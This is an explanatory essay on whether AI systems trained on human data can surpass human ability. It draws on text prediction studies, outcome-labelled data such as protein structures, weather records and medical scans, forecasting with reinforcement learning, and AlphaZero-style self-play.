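Suppose a lighthouse keeper notes the wind and air pressure every evening, and every morning he looks out of the window and writes "rain" or "dry". It rains on one morning in five. A model that has learned only this frequency gives "dry" a probability of 0.8 and "rain" 0.2, so its average loss on the morning's word is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, or about 0.50. Another model has learned from years of entries how wind and pressure lead to rain, and it gives the correct word a probability of 0.95 every time. Its loss is about 0.05. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the first model towards the second, even if the keeper has no idea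 how to forecast the weather.

The limit on exact copying still holds here, in a sense. The keeper is always right about the morning's weather because he can see it through his window, so a model that predicts his log can at best equal him. But if he had to write the morning's word the night before, the second model would easily beat him.

### Text that contains more than its writers knew

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, made this argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). (GPT is OpenAI's name for its language models.) He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves. A line might read 54,173,879, then 6,841, then 7,919. The writer only had to pick two primes and multiply them, which takes a minute or two with a pencil. A reader who sees only the first number and has to predict the second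 must find a factor, and trying each prime in order takes nearly 900 divisions. If the primes have several hundred digits each, a computer can still write the line instantly, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer predict the primes in a practical amount of time.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect a language model to do this with large primes. The example shows only that a text can be much harder to predict than to write, so predicting it can require more ability than the writer has.

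His more ordinary examples are news stories and the results sections of scientific papers. Scientists write the results after running the experiment. To predict them from the methods section, a model would have to predict the experiment's outcome, and the scientists probably ran the experiment because they couldn't do that themselves.

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds a historical example. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets night after night. He never found the law behind them, but Johannes Kepler later used his records to show that planets move in ellipses, which inspired Isaac Newton's theory of gravitation. If an AI that had read only texts written up to 1601 and had never heard of Brahe had to predict each position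 in his journal, it would lower its loss by working out when Mars would seem to turn around and move backwards across the sky. Training would strengthen whatever parts of the AI were good at this, even though Brahe could not do it himself.

AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a medical example in which doctors write case notes on a new disease they don't understand. They record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A crude model predicts "fever" because the word often appears near "cough", but to keep improving its predictions, a model would eventually need something like a theory of the disease.

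Cleo Nardo gives the example of the many games on the internet that the chess program Stockfish played against itself. A model that predicted the moves perfectly would play as well as Stockfish, no matter who typed the games in. These games count against the second premise because they are superhuman demonstrations. The logbook, the results section and Brahe's journal don't demonstrate the skill needed to predict them, so they count against the first premise instead.

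The pseudonymous writer janus, quoted in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that what a model could learn from a data set with many authors is limited by "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", not by the most capable author. That is, a model could learn whatever regularities of the world have left a trace in the text, though janus adds that this knowledge may be hard to extract.

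### People against models at guessing the next word

People are bad at predicting text. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, paid 60 people to guess each next token in passages from web pages, showing them the right answer after every guess. The participants got 29% of 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3, then two years old, scored 56% on the same data. Even a model with 125 million parameters, small for the time, beat every participant. Practice didn't help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each still scored between 26% and 32%.

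Part of the gap may have come from the way models split text into tokens, which people find unnatural. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably but did not close. They could not tell how much of the shrinkage came from removing the unnatural splits, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

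A model's training also rewards it for giving sensible probabilities to all the other tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second test to estimate people's perplexity. Perplexity restates the average loss as a number of options, so a predictor with a perplexity of 12 is as uncertain as someone choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. An earlier estimate had given humans a perplexity of 12 and GPT-3 one of 20.5, which would have put people well ahead. But the human figure came from ratings of how natural sentences sounded, and it depended on extrapolating a curve far beyond any model that existed at the time. In the second test, 54 people saw the true next token beside one that a small model had generated, and gave the odds that each was the true one. On this measure too, people did worse than GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. This result is weaker than the first, because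 people are bad at stating probabilities, some found the scoring confusing, and the test covered only 120 points in the text.

In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) had 50 people guess every one of the 5,113 words in the transcript of a podcast episode. The average participant got 28% right, almost the same as on web pages. Goldstein and colleagues also report how often the group's most popular guess and GPT-2's top guess were both right, both wrong, or right alone. These figures imply that the group was right about 37% of the time and GPT-2 about 36%, though Shlegeris and colleagues cite the 28% average as the group's score. The average participant therefore did worse than GPT-2, which was already three years old in 2022, and the group only about matched it.

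Language models have since become better still than people at predicting the next word. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) describes the problem this has caused for psychologists, who use the models to estimate how predictable a word is to a reader. It used to be that the better a model predicted text, the better its estimates matched people's reading times. From about 2022 the relationship reversed, because newer models easily predict words that still slow people down.

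Oh and Linzen think language models predict words better than people mainly because they have better memory. Few readers can complete the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", but a model that has read the fact a few times probably can. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 learned from up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. Models also keep an almost perfect record of the text in front of them. When a passage repeats one from many pages earlier, a model can give each word a probability close to one, which people can't do.

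These results refute the first premise, though for a task that hardly anyone cares about. Nobody in the training data was demonstrating how to predict text, let alone at GPT-3's level. A web page demonstrates writing, but for a model learning to predict text it works like an outcome label, because the correct next word is whatever the writer wrote, however badly people would have guessed it. Version (b), that imitation learning alone cannot pass the human level, therefore fails for the task on which base models train.

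Getting from better prediction to general intelligence is much harder. GPT-2 was better than people at predicting text but clearly worse at writing it. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor must weigh all the plausible ones, including details that don't affect whether the text makes sense. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also points out that a model may predict better than people because it stores more general knowledge, and still be bad at planning.

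### Imagining a wiser person

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made a separate and bolder claim. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance, Sutskever replied that you could ask a good enough model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. He said that such a person may not exist, but the model might be able to extrapolate from the people who do.

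Patel asked where the model would get that insight. Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people. He argued that to predict what people write, a model has to learn what produces it, including their thoughts, feelings and ways of doing things. Once it had learned how these vary from person to person, it could work out how someone with far greater mental ability would behave. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

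I think Patel's question is the right one, and this answers only part of it. The forecast can be corrected against each morning's entry in the lighthouse log, but the model's picture of a person wiser than anyone who ever wrote can't be corrected this way, because that person wrote nothing. The model has to rely on a pattern it learned from ordinary people still holding beyond their range.

Chess gives some reason for doubt. Allie played well below grandmaster level when asked to play like a grandmaster, even though its data included players of about that strength. But the small model that chained together facts from different experts went slightly beyond its sources without any correction. How far a much larger model could go beyond its sources is an empirical question, and Sutskever gave no measurement.

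People sometimes say that human text is good training material because humans have already observed and summarised the world. If so, text will help least with the parts of the world that nobody has observed yet, and a model would need to gather new observations there.

### A reward for an ability does not guarantee the ability

The prime-number example shows that perfect prediction can require enormous ability, but not that training produces that ability. One critic of Yudkowsky's essay imagines a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, encrypted with a strong cipher. Perfect play would require breaking the cipher, which makes the game harder, in one sense, than proving a famous theorem, but a program trained on it would just learn to win a third of the time.

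Another sceptic, commenting under the essay, sees no reason to think that a network of realistic size, with a realistic amount of data, could ever predict text so well. Yudkowsky also points out that people spend hours or days on some of the text they publish, while a model has to predict each token in a fixed number of steps. He offers this as evidence that the task is demanding, but it is equally a reason to expect the model to fail at parts of it.

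In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran something close to a real test of the Brahe example. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each, then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems that weren't in its training data.

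To find out whether the network had discovered gravity, they gave it some examples of the true force on a planet and trained it to predict the rest. Newton's law makes this easy, since the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The network's predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues had a program search for the formula that best described them. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems, and it found a different wrong formula each time. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When they replaced the network with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law all five times.

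They also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the true force at ten of them, and had to fill in the force at the rest. Most of the answers were poor. The models had surely read about Newton's law many times, but the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the test partly measured whether they would recognise the problem.

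In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues studied networks that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. The networks almost always chose legal moves. When one was trained to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places. But the legal moves were frequently the same on the reconstructed board as on the real one, so the network had kept as much information about the board as its training task required.

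*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains much of the failure with the planets. One mundane cause was that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. The network therefore started with no information about which bins were close together in space, and it never fully learned this.

After fixing that, Liu and colleagues varied how much of the past the network could use, then checked which quantities they could calculate from its internal activity with a linear formula. They scored each fit with R², which is 1 when the fit is perfect.

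| Positions the network could see | Shape of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Last 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

When the network was given many past positions, it essentially used Kepler's method, fitting an ellipse to the orbit and continuing the curve. When it was given only two, it could not fit an ellipse, and its method was much closer to Newton's. The researchers knew that two positions would be enough because Newton's equation of motion requires no more, so they gave the network a hint that a scientist in 1601 would not have had.

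The networks that saw a longer history of positions also predicted better, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise than calculating forces. Training therefore delivered what it rewarded, since it rewarded accurate positions and Kepler's method predicted those better than Newton's.

I think this partly supports and partly weakens the Brahe example. An AI trained on his journal might well predict Mars's movements better than he could, which is enough to refute the first premise. But it would not necessarily find the deeper law, which matters for new questions such as how to send a probe to Mars. The If Anyone Builds It page says only that training on human text is enough "in principle", and cites this kind of study as a sign that language models had not quite reached that point when the page was drafted in early 2025.

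### What comes out when the model writes

A model can also have an ability that doesn't show in its writing. Suppose the lighthouse keeper adds a forecast to his log every evening, and half of his forecasts are wrong. A model that predicts the log perfectly will write forecasts that are wrong just as often, because it is imitating his. But the same model may be much better at predicting whether he will record "rain" or "dry" the next morning. Someone can use that ability by skipping the evening forecast and asking the model for the next morning's entry.

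Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who knows a character well enough to guess his mistakes and act them out without being prone to them herself. If the model always chose the most probable words, as in a vote, that would remove the keeper's scattered mistakes but not his habitual ones.

Much intellectual work has no equivalent of the next morning's entry for a model to predict. The internet contains mathematicians' attempts at proofs, and the most likely continuation of an ordinary mathematician's attempt is more work of ordinary quality. The argument from prediction is therefore strongest where text records facts about the world, and weaker where the text is itself the work that people want done better. This is probably the best defence of version (b), and it explains why AI companies don't train models only to predict text.

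In the discussion under the essay, one commenter sets out an argument from the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a model's writing goes further wrong the longer it gets. During training, a model predicts the next token of text that people wrote, but when it writes, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. For example, a model analysing a chess game may write that the queen has been captured when it hasn't. Chess books rarely contain this kind of error, so the model is now continuing text unlike what it was trained on, and it carries on as if the queen were gone.

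In 2023, other commenters replied that people make such slips too and go back to fix them. One commenter reported that ChatGPT almost never caught its own illegal chess moves when asked to check them. When told that a move was illegal, it would apologise and try another, and sometimes it correctly identified what had been wrong. By 2026, AGI Friday's author thought that a week with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would produce more software than a week with a full-time junior developer. That would hardly be possible if errors always accumulated, though models of this kind have had a lot of training beyond predicting text.

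### Whether a predictor thinks like a person

Yudkowsky also concludes from his examples that, because predicting text is "harder than being an actual human", it would be surprising if models ended up thinking the way humans do. In a long reply, one commenter accepts that the task has no ceiling at human intelligence but rejects this inference.

Its author points out that human brains also try to predict what they will sense next, and that doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. A physicist who analyses particle collisions, for example, needs a brain that can predict what a very complicated detector will show. It is unfair to compare a perfect predictor of text with an ordinary human, since neither models nor humans come near perfection. Both have limited resources and must choose how to use them. On this view, any differences in how they think come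 from their data, design and limits.

Those limits could even make a model more like a person. If people regularly make the same mistake in a calculation, going through the same faulty steps may take less computation than predicting the mistake any other way. Random mistakes are hardly worth trying to predict. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to rebut the idea that imitating human text can't make an AI smarter than the text, and he agreed that comparing the two tasks at perfect performance would not support his claim. His rebuttal still holds, but it gives little support to his guess about how models think.

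Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published in Astral Codex Ten, describes how a team at Anthropic examined how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents the number of characters with helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and rotates them to compare the current length with the expected one. People aren't aware of doing anything like this, but they aren't aware of what their neurons do either, and Alexander notes that the brain cells that track a person's location may rely on equally strange shapes.

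## Learning from recorded outcomes instead of human answers

A model could learn to forecast rain from the lighthouse log because the morning entries recorded the weather itself, not the keeper's opinion of it. Many data sets consist entirely of records like these. People can measure many things they cannot predict, so they can supply the right answers for a task that none of them does well. The second premise, that humans cannot supply superhuman examples, does not apply to such data.

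### A sign that doctors don't know

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, 100 of them from patients with a tumour. In 80 of these, the tumour appears as a dark spot that any radiologist would recognise. The other 20 show only a faint change in texture that radiologists don't know is a sign of cancer. The scans of five healthy patients show the same change.

If radiologists label the scans, all 25 with the texture get the label "healthy". A model trained on these labels gives scans with the texture a near-zero probability of cancer, so it misses the 20 tumours. Asking a thousand more radiologists wouldn't help, because they would all make the same mistake. If the labels are biopsy results instead, 20 of the 25 scans are labelled "cancer", and the model learns to give such scans a 0.8 probability of cancer. This model can find all 100 tumours, though with five false alarms, while the first finds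 at most 80.

Nobody who helped make the second data set could read the texture. The pathologist did a different and much easier task, examining the tissue under a microscope, and the model learned to read the texture from the pathologist's answers.

### Protein structures

The best-known real case is protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and nobody can work out the shape by reading the sequence. Laboratories can measure it, usually with X-rays or an electron microscope, and they have added their results to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Researchers spent decades writing programs to predict the shapes from physics or from the evolutionary history of related proteins. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, those programs fell far short of experimental accuracy.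 AlphaFold2 learned from the structures that laboratories had measured.

The CASP contest has tested programs that predict protein shapes every two years since 1994, using proteins whose measured shapes are not yet public. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a review of research on smell and taste receptors, reports that AlphaFold2 won in 2020 with a total score of 244.0, while the runner-up scored 92.1.

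Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, think that by the 2024 contest, predictions for most single proteins agreed with the measurements about as closely as experimental error allows. For three structures, comparing the two led an assessor to suggest corrections to the laboratory's version. A model can therefore sometimes improve on the kind of label it learned from, as the network trained on wrongly labelled digits did. Human help also no longer seems to add much. Entries with human input beat fully automatic ones for much of the contest's history, but the highest-scoring entry on single proteins in 2024 was automatic.

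Predictions are worse where the archive has less relevant data. For RNA, Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that deep learning did no better than older methods, and that both did very poorly unless someone had already measured a similar structure. They think this is mainly because laboratories have measured far fewer RNA structures. Groups of proteins that bind together are also harder to predict than single proteins. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of these targets as highly challenging, especially antibodies attached to the molecules they recognise, and each team got only about a quarter of the hard ones right. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* advises caution even with single proteins if they have no detectable relative among the known structures.

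In May 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) described a large open atlas of predictions from a program called ESMFold2. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places at the contest in Rome that autumn, including for single proteins and for complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best of the structures they produce.

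### Weather

Weather services have long made forecasts by solving the equations of atmospheric physics on supercomputers. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned instead from 39 years of records of the global atmosphere. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats the step until it has a ten-day forecast. GraphCast was more accurate than the main physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, generally considered the best in the world, on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast length. The European Centre has since built its own machine-learning model, which it began running operationally alongside the physics model in February 2025.

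The records combine measurements with estimates from a physics model, which fills in the gaps because nobody measures the temperature at every height above every point of the Pacific. GraphCast therefore learned partly from human theory, but it still forecast better than the physics model it was compared with.

### What specialists cannot see

In both cases the comparison was with a computer program, because no person attempts either task unaided. Medical images allow a comparison with human specialists.

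Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the retina from 284,335 patients, with facts about the patients as labels. The networks estimated a patient's age to within 3.26 years on average, while always guessing the average age would have been off by about seven. More surprisingly, they could distinguish men from women with an AUC of 0.97. This means that, given randomly chosen photographs of one man and one woman, the network has a 97% chance of rating the man's as more likely to be male, compared with 50% for guessing.

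Eye specialists have been looking at retinas since the mid-1800s, but they did not know that a patient's sex could be predicted from one. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tested 26 ophthalmologists, who did no better than chance and no better than 31 people without their expertise. The ophthalmologists did much better after the researchers taught them features discovered with the help of a neural network. So part of the machine's advantage was that it had the answers to learn from. An ophthalmologist sees thousands of retinas but has no reason to guess each patient's sex and then check. A commenter on a post by the LessWrong user bturtel thinks it extremely unlikely that people have found all the patterns in the data they already hold, and the link between retinas and sex is one they had missed.

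Later work shows how much a model's performance depends on the number of records. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached an AUC of 0.93 with about 174,000 photographs. They did no programming and used a commercial tool that designs the network automatically. For one test photograph, the patient's recorded sex differed from the genetic sex, and the model's answer was counted as an error even though it matched the genetic sex. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, had only 2,071 training photographs, all of eyes with diabetic disease, and reached an AUC of 0.75.

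The same approach has produced a program that doctors could use to find heart problems. An electrocardiogram (ECG) is an inexpensive recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors normally need an ultrasound scan to find structural problems such as a leaking valve, and Pierre Elias, the cardiologist who led the project, says they were taught in medical school that an ECG cannot reveal these. Elias's program, EchoNext, learned from 1.2 million ECGs, each paired with an ultrasound of the same patient. NewYork-Presbyterian, the hospital system where Elias works, reported in 2025 that EchoNext identified 77% of structural heart problems in a comparison with 13 cardiologists. The cardiologists identified 64% on their own and 69% when they could see the program's results, so they would have identified more by accepting those results.

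EchoNext's labels still contain some opinion because they come from reports that clinicians wrote (AJMC, 2025). But an ultrasound shows the valve moving, so a clinician's opinion based on it is presumably much closer to the truth than one based on the ECG. The labels can therefore teach a model something that people reading the ECG don't know, even if they aren't perfectly objective.

### Forecasts that time has settled

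Language models can also learn from outcomes. Researchers collect questions about events that have already happened, such as whether a government fell by a certain date, and give the model only information from before the event. The model reasons about the question and gives a probability p. A common way to score it is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. The score then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning.

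As with the logarithmic loss, the best strategy is to give the true probability. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of p gets an average score of 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is lowest when p is 0.7, whatever human forecasters thought. If researchers had instead trained the model to match the average human forecast, it would also have learned any errors the forecasters shared.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model (14 billion parameters) on settled questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events. Its accuracy matched or beat that of OpenAI's o1, a leading model of the time. In simulated betting on the market Polymarket, it would have made a return of more than 10%. This suggests that its forecasts were sometimes better than the bettors', though real bets would be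 better evidence.

A second paper, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), used the method to improve the Brier score of the open model Qwen3-32B by 27% and halve its calibration error, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from how often the events happen. The trained model outperformed a related model with seven times as many parameters that had not been trained this way.

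The supply of questions is growing too. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a way to generate them in bulk from the daily news. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use each event more than once by scoring the forecasts a model makes on several dates before it. They also train the model to search for evidence as well as weigh it. Most of these comparisons are between models, so they are evidence that training on outcomes improves forecasting, but they don't by themselves show that the models forecast better than the best people.

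Learning this way is slow because each outcome provides little information. Suppose again that an event has a 70% chance. A forecaster who says 70% averages a score of 0.21 and one who says 60% averages 0.22, but the worse forecaster gets the better score three times in ten. It would take more than 300 such questions to clearly distinguish the difference from luck.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

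In the hospital example, every patient had a biopsy. In reality, doctors order a biopsy when something looks suspicious, so most of the 20 tumours with the unfamiliar sign would have no label until the patients fell ill. The doctors' blind spot would get into the data through their choice of whom to test.

The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski build a case against machine superintelligence on problems of this kind. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, start from a simple calculation. Suppose each person's outcome is a number from 0 to 1. Let m be the average among people whose outcomes are known, and q the share of people whose outcomes are missing. The average for everyone can then lie anywhere from

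m(1 − q) to m(1 − q) + q.

The width of this range is q. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't narrow it, because the same share is missing from the new data. In one US election poll from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't respond, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

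EchoNext had a milder form of this problem. Its makers ran it on nearly 85,000 patients without telling the patients' doctors, and it flagged more than 7,500 as high-risk. Over the following year, 55% of those flagged had an ultrasound, and nearly three-quarters of the scans found structural heart disease. By the formula, somewhere between about 41% and 86% of all flagged patients had the disease. NewYork-Presbyterian estimates that scanning the rest might have found about 2,000 more cases, but this assumes they were as likely to be ill as those who were scanned. Doctors usually have a reason for ordering a scan, so the true number is probably lower.

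Some outcomes are missing because nobody could ever observe them. If a patient takes one drug, nobody can record what another would have done for the same patient at the same time. Comparing patients who took different drugs can mislead, since doctors may have given the stronger drug to the sicker people. An ideal randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning drugs at random, but in most real trials some patients drop out or don't take what they were given.

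Dominitz and Manski argue that only a different kind of data, or credible assumptions about what is missing, can fill such gaps. They find that published machine-learning methods mostly assume the missing cases resemble the observed ones, which is often false. They conclude that the current approach to AI is not on course to do better than humans at these problems.

The mathematics is correct, but if the data cannot settle a question for a machine, they cannot settle it for an economist either. The limit applies to any learner, so it doesn't set a ceiling at the human level. The evidence is weaker for the separate claim that machines will be no better than people at choosing credible assumptions. Dominitz and Manski review the standard methods for filling gaps in data, but they don't report a test in which a machine and an expert each had to judge why some data were missing. They also accept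 that a different form of AI might do better one day. A machine could also help collect the different kind of data they ask for, by following up with people who didn't respond or by designing a trial.

A more ordinary obstacle is that some outcomes are rare and take years to appear. Poplin and colleagues also tried to predict heart attacks and similar events from retinal photographs. They needed patients who had been followed for five years, and only 631 of those patients had such an event. The model's AUC was 0.70, about the same as the 0.72 of a standard risk calculator. The photographs may contain more predictive information than a model could learn from so few events.

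### When conditions change

A model that learns from records can also make more mistakes on cases that differ from them. The sex-prediction model of Korot and colleagues was right 86.5% of the time on photographs from the project that supplied its training data, in which most people were healthy. On photographs from a London eye hospital, it was right 78.6% of the time, and only 69.4% of the time when disease affected the fovea, the centre of the retina.

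*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) tested a public version of EchoNext on 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital. Its AUC for structural heart disease overall was 0.790, compared with 0.820 on patients from the New York hospital where it had been trained. The drop was larger for aortic stenosis (a narrowing of a heart valve), from 0.859 to 0.783. The model's probabilities for individual diseases were far too high at both hospitals. In Boston, it gave aortic stenosis an average probability of 40%, when about 5% of patients had it. It could still rank patients by risk, and a simple correction based on how common each disease was in the training data fixed most of the error in the probabilities.

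In 2025 the climate researchers Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed every strong tropical cyclone from the training records of a weather model called FourCastNet. Trained without them, the model forecast ordinary weather as well as before, but it could not accurately forecast the most violent storms. When they removed the strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model had some success with violent storms there, apparently because it had learned from those in other oceans. Records from elsewhere can make up for some gaps, but a model like this may give no useful warning of a storm stronger than any in its training records.

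### From narrow systems to a general one

The systems in all these cases are narrow. AlphaFold2 cannot forecast rain, and EchoNext can only read ECGs. This is a fair objection to treating them as proof of superhuman intelligence.

A general system would need feedback on the results of decisions in nearly every field, or skills that carry over from the fields where it has feedback. For some work, records are plentiful. An online shop that changes a price knows within days how sales responded, and a programmer can see at once whether a program runs. But the results of a hip operation may take fifteen years to appear, and nobody sees how the patient would have done without it. Countries rarely change their constitutions, so there are few cases to learn from, and those cases differ in many other ways. For a written history of the French Revolution, it isn't clear what outcome the system could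 learn from. Sales and prizes are easy to count, but both depend on readers' opinions.

Forecasting is the broadest of these cases, because one model can learn from questions about elections, wars and company results, all scored in the same way. General systems can also use the records of a narrow field without special training in it. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested how well general-purpose coding agents, language models that write and run their own programs, could predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could consult databases of known sequences and structures. Without the databases, their accuracy dropped sharply, and they were barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts.

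Even a complete archive covers only what has already happened. The world's medical records, for example, do not include the results of a treatment that no doctor has given, though they may contain signs of disease that every doctor has missed. In the post mentioned earlier, bturtel argues, much as Silver and Sutton do, that a superintelligence would have to try new strategies for itself.

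## Learning by self-play and search

Board games were the first field in which machines clearly surpassed people by trying out strategies for themselves. A program that knows the rules can play against itself as many times as its computing power allows and learn from the result of each game. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) this way. It started with random moves, saw no human games, and was superhuman at all three within 24 hours.

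### What the rules already contain

A much simpler game shows how a program can get so much skill from the rules alone. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

Suppose a program knows these rules, can look two moves ahead, and remembers what it has worked out. A player facing one, two or three counters wins at once by taking them all. A player facing four loses, because every move leaves the opponent one, two or three. A player facing five, six or seven therefore wins by leaving four. A player facing eight loses, because every move leaves five, six or seven, and the same reasoning shows that 12, 16 and 20 are lost too. By the time the program gets to 21, it can find the perfect first move, which is to take one counter, without ever having seen anyone play.

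The rules of chess and Go determine which moves are best, but the games have too many positions for a program to work through them all. AlphaZero therefore uses a neural network to estimate the value of positions it has never encountered, and improves the estimates by playing against itself.

### The AlphaZero loop

For any position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, but these outputs are meaningless before training.

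The program doesn't simply play the move that the network rates most probable. It first runs a search, which during training consists of 800 simulated lines of play. At each step of a line, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average estimate for the positions that earlier lines reached through a move. P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The bonus U is larger when P is high and shrinks with every visit, so the search begins with the moves the network favours and switches to others if the results are poor.

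Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 70% and a quiet retreat 5%. The search looks at the capture first and finds that it loses a rook a few moves later, so Q for the capture falls. By the end, the search has tried the retreat 600 times, the capture 120 times and everything else 80 times. These counts become the search's own probabilities, 75%, 15% and 10%, and the program picks its move from them. It plays both sides like this until the game is over, and the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

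Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where p stands for the network's probabilities and π for the search's (the full formula adds a small penalty on large parameters). The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second is the cross-entropy loss used for language models, except that the network is learning to predict the search's choices instead of a person's words. When a similar position next comes up, the network gives the retreat more than 5%, so the search reaches it sooner and can spend more of its 800 lines looking further ahead. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, ran the loop for 700,000 training steps in each game.

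The loop works because the network plays much better with search than without it. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured the difference for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The network was rated 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. By the usual rating formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search. Adding search to the network therefore always gives it a better player to copy.

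In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed a very similar loop for the board game Hex and described it as an extension of imitation learning. They first trained a network to copy a plain search program, and the network roughly matched it, winning 87 of 162 games. When they let the network guide the search, the combination beat the plain program in 97% of games. Doubling the number of lines the plain program examined gave a win rate of only 56%.

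Anthony and colleagues point out that the strength of the search limits how good the new network can become in each round. So the first premise, that a learner can only reach a level its examples show, is roughly true of any single round. But the next search uses the improved network, which raises the limit. The argument fails on its second premise, because the examples don't come from humans.

Two other features help the program improve. It adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so it sometimes examines moves the network would have ignored. Pooling human games cannot introduce new moves this way. The search also averages the network's estimates over many positions, so the network's errors tend to cancel, as scattered mistakes do in a vote.

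Self-play and search don't guarantee that every round of training brings an improvement. To keep AlphaGo Zero from getting worse, DeepMind tested each new network against the best one so far and adopted it only if it won at least 55% of the games. DeepMind dropped this test for AlphaZero, which still improved.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The programs that beat humans at chess in the 1990s relied on knowledge that grandmasters had helped to write down. That didn't work for Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, explains that Go was too subtle for scientists to find successful rules of thumb, so programs had to learn the game.

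The original AlphaGo learned partly from human games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how it combined a policy network, which proposes moves, with a value network, which judges positions. The policy network first learned to predict about 30 million moves from the games of strong players on an internet server, then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

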